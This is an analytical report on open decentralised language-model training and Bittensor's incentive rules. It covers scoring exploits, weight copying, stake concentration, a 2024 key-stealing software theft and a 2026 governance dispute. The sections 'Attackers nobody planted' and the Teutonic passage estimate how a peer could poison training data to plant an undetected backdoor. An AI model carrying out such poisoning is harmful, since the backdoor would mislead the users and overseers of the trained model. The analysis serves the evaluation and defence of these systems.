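Lidin and colleagues squared the scores so that someone with ten graphics processors would train one good update instead of registering ten weak peers. Whether this works depends on how fast the score grows with computing power. Suppose an idle peer has the lowest score, 0, and an entry trained on one processor scores 1. The squared scores of ten such entries add up to 10, so a single update trained on all ten processors must score more than about 3.2 to earn a larger reward.

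| Score of one entry trained on ten processors | Share of pay with one entry | Share of pay with ten one-processor entries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (proportional to computing power) | 28.6% | 3.8% |
| 3.2 (proportional to its square root) | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 3.8% |

The rule favours one strong entry only if ten processors score more than about 3.2 times as much as one. Lidin and colleagues simulated a peer that trained on twice as much text as a standard peer. It clearly earned a higher rating, but the paper doesn't say how much higher for a given amount of computing. Since the rating depends on rank, a peer that already wins nearly every comparison probably gains little from more processors. Subtracting the lowest score does push people towards merging, because weak entries near the bottom earn almost nothing.

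An owner with ten processors could train a single update on the text assigned to all ten of their accounts, then submit it from each account with a little noise added to disguise the copies. Every submission would then have been trained on its account's assigned text. If all ten scored 10, they would collect 80% of the pay. Each account's text would make up only a tenth of the training, so the test would give noisier results and μ would fall. But even if this halved every score, the ten accounts would collect 50% of the pay, compared with 28.6% for a single entry.

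Negative scores can also let idle accounts earn money. Suppose ten honest peers score 10 each and one owner has ten idle accounts. The idle accounts score 0, because μ starts at zero, and they earn nothing as long as 0 is the lowest score. The owner then opens another account, which deliberately does worse on its assigned text than on other text and scores −5. Each honest peer now has 15² = 225 points and each idle account has 5² = 25, so the idle accounts collect 250 of the 2,500 points, or 10% of the pay. Raising negative scores to zero before dividing the money would prevent this, but the published formula doesn't include that step.

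### Templar-1B

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train Templar-1B, a 1.2-billion-parameter model, for 20,000 rounds. Anyone could register, and nobody checked their identity or hardware. Each round, validators tested five peers in depth, and the peers averaged the top 15 updates. Peers received a script, which they could change, that trained on about 400,000 tokens, or word fragments, per round.

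For comparison, the team trained a model of the same size centrally, on 15 machines that each processed 400,000 tokens per round. The scores below are percentages on standard tests of everyday reasoning (HellaSwag), physical common sense (PIQA) and school science (ARC-Easy).

| | Tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
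| Central training | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |

The two models are about equally good after the same number of rounds, but the peers may have used up to two-thirds more text. In the first half of the run, Templar-1B's loss fell faster than the central model's. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that the payments got peers to process more data or improve their settings, which is plausible. The comparison doesn't show how much computing the open run needed to match the central one, because nobody could measure what the peers used.

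With five tests per round, at least 10 of the 15 updates in each average had no loss test that round and were included because of their peers' past scores. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious peer may behave in a way that this scoring doesn't detect, and that a peer can do damage with one very bad update before its score falls. To limit the damage from a single update, they rescale every update to the same length, so that no peer contributes more than a fifteenth of the average. They report that this greatly reduced the effect of faulty peers in practice, but give no measurements.

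They also found that peers need identical copies of the model. In an earlier version of the system, the copies drifted apart, and the validator couldn't determine whether a poor score came from a bad update or from a different starting point.

### Covenant-72B

By March 2026 the team, now called Covenant AI, had used Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, a run described in *Covenant-72B*. The model takes up about 290 GB, far too much for 20 peers to send one another every round, so the peers used a compression method called SparseLoCo, described in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026). Each peer trains for 30 steps on its own and computes how far each parameter has moved. It divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each block, rounded to one of four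 levels. It keeps the remainder and adds most of it to the next round's changes. This cuts each upload to about 2 GB.

The compression reduces quality only slightly. Sarfi and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model with eight workers. With SparseLoCo, each worker sent 17 MB in each of 163 rounds, and the final loss was 2.70. Ordinary training reached 2.69, but each worker had to send 1 GB in each of 2,445 rounds.

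In each round, the 72B run gave peers 20 minutes to train and took another 70 seconds on average to exchange updates. *Covenant-72B* gives these times for connections of at most 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. That can't be right, since downloading 20 updates of 2 GB at that speed would take more than ten minutes. The numbers fit if the limit was 500 mega*bytes* per second, which is eight times faster and beyond most home connections. The hardware requirement excluded more people than the connection did, because the organisers expected every peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre processors. When the run averaged updates from the maximum of 20 peers, it used at least 160 B200s.

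On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in a round and 16.9 had theirs included in the average. Rounds often included fewer updates than the limit of 20, so the checks must have rejected some. *Covenant-72B* doesn't break the rejections down into copying, bad data and honest faults. It counts at least 70 peer identities over the whole run and calls this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can pass from one participant to another. But one party can also hold several identities, so the number of participants could be lower than 70.

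| | Covenant-72B | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who trained it | Anyone with the hardware | Approved participants | Approved participants | One organisation | Meta |
| Parameters | 72 billion | 10 billion | 40 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 32.7 | 24.2 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
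| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 56.8 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 70.3 | 63.7 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (who a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 63.3 | 57.0 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

The open run produced a model about as good as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023, trained on roughly half as much text. The model was three points behind LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU until the last 14.2 billion tokens of training, about 1.3% of the total. Those tokens were a richer mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics, and they raised its score from 62.5 to 67.1, ahead of LLaMA-2-70B. *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that users would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

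Covenant-72B also did much better than the two runs that admitted only approved participants, but this is weak evidence on whether vetting helps. INTELLECT-1 has a seventh as many parameters, and the runs used different text and training recipes. Even among the vetted runs, the 40-billion-parameter Consilience scored lower than the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 on all four tests in the table. Nobody has published a fair comparison, which would train the same model on the same data twice, once with vetted participants and once open to anyone.

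### What the peers still had to trust

In the 2025 run, the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of chosen peers and the saved copies of the model that newcomers started from. Lidin and colleagues did this for simplicity and said later versions could spread the job across validators. *Covenant-72B* still describes one validator that picks the contributors and broadcasts the list. Several validators score the peers for payment, and Bittensor combines their scores, but training follows the one validator's list. If that validator were dishonest, it could leave out honest peers or favour its own accounts.

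The organisers also controlled the training settings during the run, although they didn't control the peers' machines. When fewer peers took part than planned, they held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to lengthen the training. When progress slowed near the end, they shrank the step that peers took after averaging. Peers can run whatever code they like, but the model of a peer that ignores such a change drifts away from the validator's copy, and the peer loses pay.

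Every update passes through a cloud storage company, which was Cloudflare in the 2026 run. Peers therefore don't have to connect to one another directly, and every upload gets a reliable timestamp. However, an outage would stop the exchange, and the company's clock determines who met the deadline.

The scoring relies on peers not knowing which text the validator will use for the loss test. A peer that could predict the sample would train on it and score highly without improving the model much. Lidin and colleagues don't describe a way for peers to check the validator's draw afterwards, whereas contributors can check Harris and Waggoner's sealed test set.

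Peers pay for hardware in ordinary money and earn Bittensor tokens, so their willingness to work depends on the token's price. Neither paper reports what peers earned or spent, so readers cannot tell whether the payments covered computing costs or some peers took part at a loss, hoping the token's price would rise.

### Attackers nobody planted

The two runs show that open participation can produce a competent model with real money at stake, but not how well Gauntlet resists attack, because nobody knows whether a capable attacker took part. The organisers could test its resistance by secretly entering hostile peers of their own and counting how many the validator catches, but neither paper reports doing so.

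Neither paper tests the finished model for hidden behaviour either. The results are benchmark scores and, for Covenant-72B, sample answers. Experiments by Ersoy and colleagues and by Biswas and colleagues suggest that a backdoor might not show up in these or in the loss test. At the settings in *Covenant-72B*, a peer trains on 30 × 192 = 5,760 text sequences per round. An attacker who poisoned 1% of them would train on about 58 bad sequences every round, and the other 99% would probably earn a normal score. The attacker would contribute about a seventeenth of the average, which would dilute the poison, but could repeat the attack for thousands of rounds.

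Scaling updates to the median length protects against a single oversized update, which worried Lidin and colleagues, but not against small updates that steadily push the model in one direction.

### Other open runs in 2026

*Agora* describes a run from 14 May to 23 June 2026 in which Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Pluralis split the model into seven parts and each machine held only one, so a contributor needed 24 GB of graphics memory instead of eight data-centre processors. In total, 330 machines took part. Per unit of computing power, they trained at 63% of the speed of a central cluster. The loss stayed slightly above that of a central reference run, which covered the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps.

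Pluralis calls the run permissionless, but a central service screened the machines that asked to join. It could check their memory and connection speed and whether they were running unmodified software, and it could bar anyone by refusing to renew their credentials. The service turned down 99.98% of the 3.3 million requests it received, mostly because the run was full at 60 contributors. The requests came from 612 internet addresses, about a third of which got in at some point. Pluralis also ran 44 machines of its own, which handled the first and last parts of the model and did all the averaging.

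Gauntlet accepts any machine and tests its updates. *Agora* does roughly the opposite, checking a machine's software before admitting it. It then averages the machine's parameters with those of other machines without measuring whether they lower the loss. Machines that report processing more examples get more weight, so an attacker who got past the software check could exaggerate how many it had processed. Contributors received no payment that would give them a reason to free-ride, but an attacker might want to poison the model without being paid.

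Covenant AI left Bittensor after its 72B run, and within four days a new team had replaced its system with a contest called Teutonic, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*. Participants submit whole models instead of updates, according to the model card, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Each challenger starts from the current best model, the "king", and its owner may train it on any data with any method. An evaluator measures both models' loss on the same text, which it selects using the hash of the block that contains the submission. The challenger wins only if a statistical test shows, with 99.9% confidence, that its loss is more than 0.0015 below the king's.

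This fixes two problems that Zanolini and Le found in contests, because contestants can't know the test text before they submit and rarely win by luck. If all 2,163 challengers between 2 June and 10 August had been no better than the king, about two at most would have beaten it by chance, but 203 won. The best of them has 8.6 billion parameters and scores 75.3 on MMLU, compared with 67.1 for Covenant-72B, which is more than eight times larger. Some of that lead could come from benchmark questions in the training data, since participants chose their own data and the model card lists no check for this.

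Poisoning is easier when a winning challenger replaces the whole model than when updates are averaged. A challenger with a backdoor needs to win only one duel, no honest updates dilute the backdoor, and every later challenger trained from that model could inherit it. The model card documents no safety training that might remove a backdoor.

Winning a duel also didn't guarantee that a model was better overall. The card lists the 191st king, from 1 August, as the best, even though 12 later models each beat the king before them. The organisers changed the mixture of test text during the contest, which may explain why the later winners ended up worse overall.

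## Measurements of who earns and who decides on Bittensor

Gauntlet's validators post their scores to Bittensor, whose rules convert those scores into payments. The same rules apply to all 128 of the network's subnets, each a separate market for one task, such as training a model, answering prompts or storing files. An owner sets up each subnet and writes its rules, miners do the work, and validators score the miners. Delegators lend their tokens to a validator and receive part of its earnings.

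The network's main token is TAO. The chain created 1 TAO with every 12-second block until December 2025 and has since created half a TAO per block, or about 3,600 a day. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) values this at about $1.2 million a day. Since February 2025, each subnet has also had its own token, called alpha, which it uses to pay its participants. The new TAO supports the price of alpha, mostly by going into pools where holders can exchange one token for the other.

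Within a subnet, miners have traditionally received 41% of the new tokens, validators and their delegators 41%, and the owner 18%. According to Bittensor's documentation page *Emissions*, this was still the rule in summer 2026. An upgrade in October, described in Bittensor's *Releases*, lets each owner choose a different split once a week. Owners can take up to 33%, validators can get at most 50%, and miners must get at least 33%. The upgrade itself did not change anyone's pay.

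### How scores become pay

A rule called Yuma Consensus combines the validators' scores. Each validator divides a total of 1 among the subnet's miners. The chain then calculates a consensus score C for each miner j, normally every 72 minutes:

C_j = the highest w for which Σ S_i × [W_ij ≥ w] ≥ 0.5

S_i is validator i's share of the stake, and W_ij is the score that validator i gave to miner j. The square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 if it isn't. In other words, the consensus is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake are willing to give. The chain cuts any higher score down to the consensus and pays miners in proportion to

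R_j = Σ S_i × min(W_ij, C_j)

Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give miner A scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. Only the third validator, with 25% of the stake, scores A above 0.2, so the consensus is 0.2 and the chain cuts that validator's 0.9 to 0.2. If the third validator held 51% instead, the consensus would be 0.9. The table shows how this affects everyone's pay if the subnet has one other miner, B, who gets the rest of each validator's score.

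| | Third validator holds 25% | Third validator holds 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus scores for A and B | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| A's share of miners' pay | 24% | 85% |
| B's share of miners' pay | 76% | 15% |
| Third validator's share of validators' pay | 9% | 78% |

The last row follows from how validators earn. At the default settings, and if scores stay the same, a validator's pay is proportional to its stake times the part of its scores left after the cut. With 25% of the stake, the third validator keeps 0.3 of its total score of 1. With 51%, it keeps the full 1, and the other two keep 0.3 each.

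The rule therefore penalises disagreement with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. If miner A deserved 0.9, the validator who noticed would still lose most of its pay. Bittensor smooths validators' earnings over time, partly to reward those who recognise a good miner early. But by default the chain cuts the scores before smoothing them, so the early validator gets no credit for the part of its score above the consensus.

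### What a minority can still gain

The main assumption in Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* is that honest validators hold most of the stake. Even then, a large minority can influence the outcome when honest validators disagree.

Suppose a coalition holds 40% of the stake and six honest validators hold 10% each. An honest miner and a coalition miner do equally good work, and the honest validators give each of them scores of 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 thousandths. The coalition gives the honest miner nothing, so a score for that miner needs support from five of the six honest validators, and the consensus is 6. The coalition scores its own miner very highly, so that miner needs only one honest supporter, and the consensus is 10. After scores above the consensus are cut down to it, the stake-weighted total is 8.5 for the coalition's miner and 3.5 for the honest one, so the coalition's miner earns 2.4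 times as much for the same work.

The coalition gives up the validator pay that comes from honest miners, so this plan isn't always profitable. Bittensor simulated networks with 512 participants to find out when it is. An honest group with 60% of the stake kept its share only if its miners did at least 60% of the subnet's useful work when honest validators agreed exactly, 67% when their scores typically varied by 20% of the average, and 73% when they varied by 40%. Bittensor reports that the variation on real subnets is usually between 20% and 40%. At 40%, a coalition with 40% of the stake that does 30% of the useful work can gain a majority over time, because new tokens add to its stake.

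These figures assume that miners and validators get equal pay. When Bittensor reduced validators' share to a quarter of their combined pay, honest miners had to do 78% of the useful work instead of 73%. An owner could now create this situation with a split of 20% for validators, 60% for miners and 20% for the owner. Changing the 50% threshold doesn't help much either. A lower threshold lets smaller coalitions decide scores, and a threshold of 60% gives no protection if honest validators hold less than 60% of the stake. According to Bittensor, only the network's central governance can change the threshold.

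### How many wallets make a majority

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) measured how concentrated stake and rewards were, using 6.66 million daily records for 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets that existed between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and they held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, under 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake. Rewards were less concentrated, with a median of 24% going to the top 1% of wallets. Concentration was lower in older subnets and in those with more wallets.

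The percentages of wallets overstate the concentration. A subnet normally has room for 256 participants, but some subnets in the study had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, so many of those wallets must have come and gone. Most wallets also belonged to miners, who don't need much stake. If 64 validators split all the stake equally in a subnet with 10,000 wallets, the top 1% of wallets would hold all of it.

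Another of Lui and Sun's measures avoids this problem. It adds up the squares of the wallets' shares, and 1 divided by the total gives an effective number of holders. If ten wallets held 10% each, the total would be 0.1 and the effective number 10. The median total for stake was 0.089, so a typical subnet was about as concentrated as if 11 wallets held equal amounts. By the antitrust cut-offs that Lui and Sun list, this is an unconcentrated market, but about half a dozen wallets could still set every miner's pay.

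Counting wallets can make control look less concentrated than it is, because one owner may control several of the largest wallets. It can also make control look more concentrated than it is, because much of a validator's stake may belong to delegators, who can move it if they don't like the validator's scores.

### Stake, rewards and "performance"

Lui and Sun also found that rewards followed stake much more closely than they followed performance. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means two quantities rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relationship.

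| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80–0.95 | About 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50–0.80 | 0.10–0.30 |

The high correlation between validators' rewards and their stake is part of the design, since the formula multiplies stake by the surviving part of the scores. Miners' rewards depend on the validators' stake and not on their own, so the correlation for miners needs another explanation. Successful miners may leave their earnings staked, in which case their high stake would result from their high rewards.

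The low correlation with performance is hard to interpret because Lui and Sun measured miners' performance by "trust", the fraction of a miner's total score that survives the cut. Trust measures how far validators agree about a miner, not how good the miner's work is. A miner whom every validator gives the same tiny score has perfect trust and rightly earns almost nothing. In the earlier example, A's trust is 0.2/0.375 = 53%, because the third validator overrated A. Nobody can update this part of the study, because Bittensor has stopped calculating trust for miners.

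This also undermines Lui and Sun's proposal to base miners' pay partly on trust. In their tests, the change raised the correlation between performance and reward by up to 0.36, but only by paying for trust directly. If pay depended on trust alone, a miner whom everybody considers useless would earn as much as one whom everybody considers excellent.

Their other main proposal is to cap voting stake at the amount held by the wallet at the 88th percentile. The chain would ignore anything a wallet held above that. In their data, this raised the median share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%, and the result was stable across daily, weekly and monthly records. Formulas that shrink large stakes gradually raised the share only two- or threefold.

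The test assumes that nobody reacts to the cap. Suppose the limit is 10,000 tokens and someone owns 200,000. With one wallet they would have 10,000 votes, but with twenty they would have all 200,000. Bittensor's current rules make very small wallets harder to use, because a validator needs at least 1,000 tokens' worth of stake and a place on the subnet, but they wouldn't prevent a split into twenty. The share of wallets needed for a majority would then look healthy even though the same person still had the votes. Splitting gains nothing when votes are proportional to stake, and a cap gives up that advantage.

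Lui and Sun both work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project, so they have a commercial interest in how Bittensor compares with its rivals. Their data came from public records, though, so others can check the counts. The more serious limitation is that the data end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets and counts votes. Lui and Sun call measuring the effect of that change "a pressing empirical task".

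### How subnets get their share

Before the change, the 64 largest validators voted on how much new TAO each subnet received. Since then, the amount has depended on the market for subnet tokens, under a rule that has changed several times.

| Period | What determined a subnet's share of new TAO |
|---|---|
| Until February 2025 | Votes of the 64 largest validators |
| February to November 2025 | Price of the subnet's token |
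| November 2025 to June 2026 | Net amount of TAO that people staked in the subnet, as a moving average |
| From June 2026 | Moving average of the token's price, reduced if the subnet withholds miners' pay |
| Since 27 July 2026 | The same, with a penalty for subnets below a threshold |

People who buy a subnet's token now effectively judge the subnet, but they don't test any miner's work. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* points out that the subnets that attract the most money also receive the most new tokens, which can attract more money. Bittensor bases the shares on slow moving averages, so a brief burst of buying has little effect, but a wealthy backer can still increase a subnet's share by buying its token and holding it for months.

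The July 2026 rule deliberately concentrates the payments. It multiplies each subnet's share of demand, s, by

s³ / (s³ + θ³)

and then scales the results to add up to 100%. The threshold θ is the share of the subnet at which the running total, starting from the largest, reaches 61% of all demand. Before scaling, a subnet with twice the threshold keeps 89% of its share, one at the threshold keeps half, and one with half the threshold keeps 11%. Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) explains that owners were collecting tokens for subnets that nobody used, which kept the price of a place on the network at about 1,300 TAO.

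Bittensor projected that the top eight subnets' share of new TAO would rise from 32.8% to 52.7%, that the effective number of subnets would fall from about 50 to 22, and that the threshold would sit at the 33rd-largest subnet. When the rule took effect, *The emission gate (spec 440)*, a page by Taostats, a company that tracks the network, put the threshold at the 18th. Taostats deducts miners' pay that subnets withhold, which may explain part of the gap. Any remaining gap would mean that payments were even more concentrated than Bittensor expected. One subnet received about 16.6% of the new TAO, or roughly 600 TAO a day.

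Voting power within a subnet also changed, and a validator's votes now equal its alpha plus 18% of the TAO that it and its delegators have staked on "root", a pool that covers the whole network. A validator with 10,000 alpha and 50,000 root TAO has 10,000 + 9,000 = 19,000 votes. When the system began, no alpha existed, so all votes came from root stake. According to Bittensor's *Emission*, the 18% was chosen so that the two kinds of stake would reach equal weight in about 100 days. A new subnet still starts with very little alpha, so the largest holders of root stake control its scores at first. Nearly half of all TAO was on root in July 2026.

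### Earnings since the change

Nobody appears to have repeated Lui and Sun's count of wallets since the change, but FlowSniper's *The Subnet Hierarchy* has newer data on validators' earnings. It used 860,642 daily records from the year to 12 June 2026, covering 25 of the largest validators. For each subnet, it compared what delegators earned per token with each validator over the last 90 days of that period. Two validators between them paid best on 96 of the 128 subnets, and four paid best on 116. On the median subnet, the best validator paid 12% more than the median validator.

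FlowSniper concludes that good validators are good on every subnet, but the data fit other explanations. On more than half of the subnets, the best validator's lead was between 10% and 13%. Skill at judging miners would probably vary more between tasks as different as training models and storing files. A low commission would give a similar lead on every subnet, although FlowSniper reports that the advertised commission barely predicted what delegators earned on root. Copying the consensus could also produce a similar lead across subnets, but FlowSniper didn't test for it.

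FlowSniper doesn't name its authors. It discloses that it stakes by default with one of the two leading validators and says it has no commercial relationship with that validator. The yields are in alpha and overstate what delegators gain. In an earlier report, FlowSniper found that the median delegator on a subnet lost money in TAO over a month despite advertised annual yields above 50%, because the price of alpha fell.

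The records also show that the same firms judge miners on nearly every subnet. Of the 25 validators, 21 were active on more than 120 subnets. Testing miners properly on 120 different tasks would be expensive, and validators on Bittensor can spend less by letting someone else do the scoring or by copying the scores.

The first option uses "child" keys, which let validators share rewards with a key that somebody else runs. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Rolls Out Major Mainnet Upgrade* describes this as the dominant way for validators to operate and reports that it let them earn without adding any real checking. Bittensor responded by taking a cut, due to rise in steps from 1% to 18%, of rewards that pass between keys with different owners. Copying avoids the cut, so it may become more attractive.

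### Copying scores

Bittensor calls it weight copying when a validator free-rides on other validators' work. The copier reads their published scores, calculates the consensus and submits it as its own judgment. This can pay better than honest work because the chain never cuts a score that equals the consensus.

Suppose three honest validators each hold 30% of the stake and a copier holds 10%. The honest validators give miner A scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and miner B scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The consensus is 0.5 for each miner, and the copier submits those scores. The first and third validators each lose 0.1 of their total score to the cut, so the copier earns 11% more per token than they do without testing any miners.

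Copying also makes it harder to correct a score. If copiers hold 40% of the stake and repeat the last consensus, a miner who improves can get a higher score only with the support of half the total stake. That support must all come from the other 60%, so five-sixths of the honest stake has to agree. The honest-majority assumption can fail in practice even if the copiers aren't hostile, because the rule works only if a majority of the stake judges the work.

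*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), by Opentensor, the foundation that developed the network, proposed commit-reveal as a remedy, which leaves copiers with only old scores. Opentensor proved that honest work can beat copying under this system. In the proof's example, the right scores have a 50% chance of changing each round, and using outdated scores costs a copier more than twice as much as honest validation. The result covers a single round and doesn't apply if miners' scores stay the same.

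Opentensor then added an imaginary copier with 5% of the stake to about two days of records from 30 subnets, and varied how long the scores stayed hidden. On 20 subnets, a long enough delay pushed the copier's pay per token below the median validator's. A delay of 72 minutes was enough on five of these, and the longest delay needed was almost 23 hours. On the other ten, the copier matched or beat the median even with a delay of about a day.

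Copying may continue even when it pays less than the median. A copier who stops can delegate to an honest validator, but that validator normally kept 18% as commission, so copying remains the better choice until it pays less than 82% of the median. It didn't fall that far on any of the 30 subnets. Even where hiding the scores worked well, copying typically paid about 95% of the median. Some of the real validators in the records may also have been copying, which would have raised the median that Opentensor used for comparison. Two days of records also give little information about delays of a day.

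New miners must earn a good enough score within a grace period or lose their place, and hiding scores for longer uses up more of that period. Opentensor advised owners to extend the grace period by the length of time scores are hidden.

### Later changes

About six weeks later, Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) proposed a second remedy, "liquid alpha". Normally, a validator's claim on a miner's success adjusts at the same speed for every miner. Liquid alpha varies the speed from miner to miner, to increase the advantage of validators who recognise an improvement early over those who recognise it late.

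Opentensor simulated a copier five rounds behind. When one miner's score rose by 0.5, liquid alpha cut the copier's share of dividends by about a quarter, from 0.0071 to 0.0053. When the score rose by only 0.1, liquid alpha cut the share by 6%, and from the eighth round onward it helped the copier. In tests on real records, liquid alpha shortened the delay needed to make copying unprofitable on eight subnets, in one case from 15 scoring rounds to seven. On some other subnets, neither remedy was enough to make copying unprofitable.

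Bittensor now offers both delayed score reveals and liquid alpha. Validators encrypt their scores and the chain reveals them automatically after a delay, so nobody can skip the reveal. Liquid alpha works only on subnets that also use Yuma3, an optional version of the consensus rule, and each subnet's owner decides whether to turn them on. An upgrade in August 2026 added a choice of settings for liquid alpha.

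Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, a documentation page updated that month, says commit-reveal makes copying "impossible", except when miners' rankings hardly change while the scores are hidden. In that case, it says, old scores are still accurate and "nothing can prevent weight copying". The page advises owners to design tasks in which miners have to keep improving, and suggests the latest version of liquid alpha to remove copiers where rankings change only about once a week. It gives no figures on how many validators still copy.

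This exception applies to many useful subnets. A storage service with reliable miners should have stable rankings, so its owner would have to make the task less predictable just to catch copiers. An owner could instead score validators on occasional tests with known answers, which Opentensor mentioned in 2024 but left for later work.

Bittensor's planned upgrades include "Null Consensus", which subnets could choose to adopt. Validators would earn in proportion to their stake, whatever scores they gave, and the scores of the validator with the most stake would determine miners' pay. Copying others' scores would no longer earn validators more, and careful scoring wouldn't either. An attacker who wanted to control a subnet's payments to miners would need more stake than any other single validator, which could be far less than half of the subnet's total.

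## Case reports from live schemes

Staked validators decide how much each Bittensor miner earns, but a much smaller group can change the rules or stop the network. A theft in 2024 and a public quarrel in 2026 showed the extent of that group's power. These cases and the others below came to light because somebody lost money or complained, so they are weak evidence of how often such things happen.

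### A theft that stopped the chain

On 2 July 2024 a thief emptied a number of Bittensor wallets of about 32,000 TAO, then worth $8 million. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) gives the Opentensor Foundation's timeline. The thefts began at 19:06 UTC, and the foundation noticed unusual transfers at 19:26. At 19:41 it put the network's validators (here, the computers that produce blocks) behind a firewall, which stopped all transactions. The chain still hadn't restarted about 35 hours later.

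According to Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), somebody used leaked credentials in May to upload a fake version of Bittensor's Python software to the public site from which users download it. The fake version sent users' private keys to a web address resembling the foundation's. The foundation released its own version with the same version number that day, and Manifold suspects that a slow chain upgrade hid the resulting error message. The thief waited until July to use the keys, and did not break the blockchain or any reward rule.

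Manifold, a company that helped with the response, worked with the operators of a bridge that moves TAO to Ethereum. They closed the bridge at 19:31, ten minutes before the chain stopped. The thief had already moved 3,000 TAO across, and sent another 10,000 into the closed bridge without knowing that it would not reach Ethereum.

A few people stopped the network within 35 minutes of the first theft and probably saved their users a good deal of money. They could do this because, according to Bittensor's *Chain consensus*, only approved "authorities" can produce blocks or vote to make them final. Other people can run a computer that checks the chain, but neither that nor holding TAO makes them an authority. Privileged administrators can change the list of authorities.

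Harris and Waggoner's contracts assume that a contributor can always send a transaction before a deadline. If someone can switch off the chain for a day and a half, a contributor could miss a reveal through no fault of their own. Bittensor plans to let TAO holders choose block producers by staking. It expects to make the change within roughly a year but gives no fixed date.

Protection against front-running also depends on the approved producers. Since December 2025, users have been able to keep a transaction encrypted until it enters a block. According to Bittensor's roadmap (2026), this relies on a single key held by the block's producer, who could presumably read the transaction early. The roadmap lists a version without that weakness as a prerequisite for opening up block production.

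### Covenant AI's accusations

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI, the team that trained Covenant-72B, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, wrote that the network's promise that nobody controls it was "a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network and of taking four specific actions against Covenant. Steeves responded to those four accusations the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

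| Dare's accusation | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended the new tokens going to Covenant's subnets | He has no power to do so. He sold some of his tokens in the three subnets, which affected their share as any sale would |
| He took away the team's control of its chat channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that contained honest criticism, and later restored the ability |
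| He "deprecated" the team's infrastructure | He didn't know what this meant |
| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on the team | The sales were small, at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams |

The first and last accusations may describe the same events. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a subnet's share of new TAO still followed the net amount of TAO that people staked in it, averaged over about 87 days. A large holder could therefore reduce a subnet's income by selling, without any special access to the chain. To the subnet's team, this would look much like punishment. Whether it was punishment depends on Steeves's motive, which can't be determined from the public record of trades.

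The size of the sales is also unclear. According to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026), Steeves put them at less than 1% of his investment, while a subnet owner known as Fish, who sided with him, put them at roughly 5% of Steeves's token holdings. The two percentages may be shares of different totals. Fish also said that Steeves had built the first versions of two of the subnets and given Dare the owner's key to one of them for free.

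Steeves said he sold because Covenant's subnets weren't running and were "burning" nearly all of the miners' pay (destroying the tokens instead of paying them out). Burning that much was common. Gaspar reports that on 16 April, 67 of the 128 subnets were burning at least 99% of miners' pay and only 20 were burning none.

Dare's conduct is better documented than Steeves's. Within hours of the announcement, Dare sold subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million. TAO Daily cites two transfers, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO. The three subnets' tokens fell by as much as 40% almost instantly, so miners and delegators who had kept their earnings in those tokens bore much of the loss. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement.

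Gaspar writes that Steeves "dispelled" many of the allegations, but a denial alone doesn't disprove them, and Gaspar owns a data service that benefits from interest in Bittensor. TAO Daily, which covers Bittensor for its supporters, reports that even harsh critics of the exit saw some merit in the governance complaint. Steeves's point-by-point answer didn't address that complaint.

### Who holds the keys

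Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) describes a process in which three employees of the Opentensor Foundation, called the Triumvirate, propose changes. A change takes effect only if a majority of a Senate of large validators approves it. According to the page, an attacker would have to compromise a member of the Triumvirate and also control most of the Senate's seats.

By mid-2026 developers had removed the Senate's code, according to Bittensor's *Governance* (2026), which says that there is "no on-chain voting today." The Triumvirate now holds sudo, the power to make software upgrades and any other privileged change. The February roadmap describes a two-out-of-three arrangement, so two people's keys are enough to make these changes.

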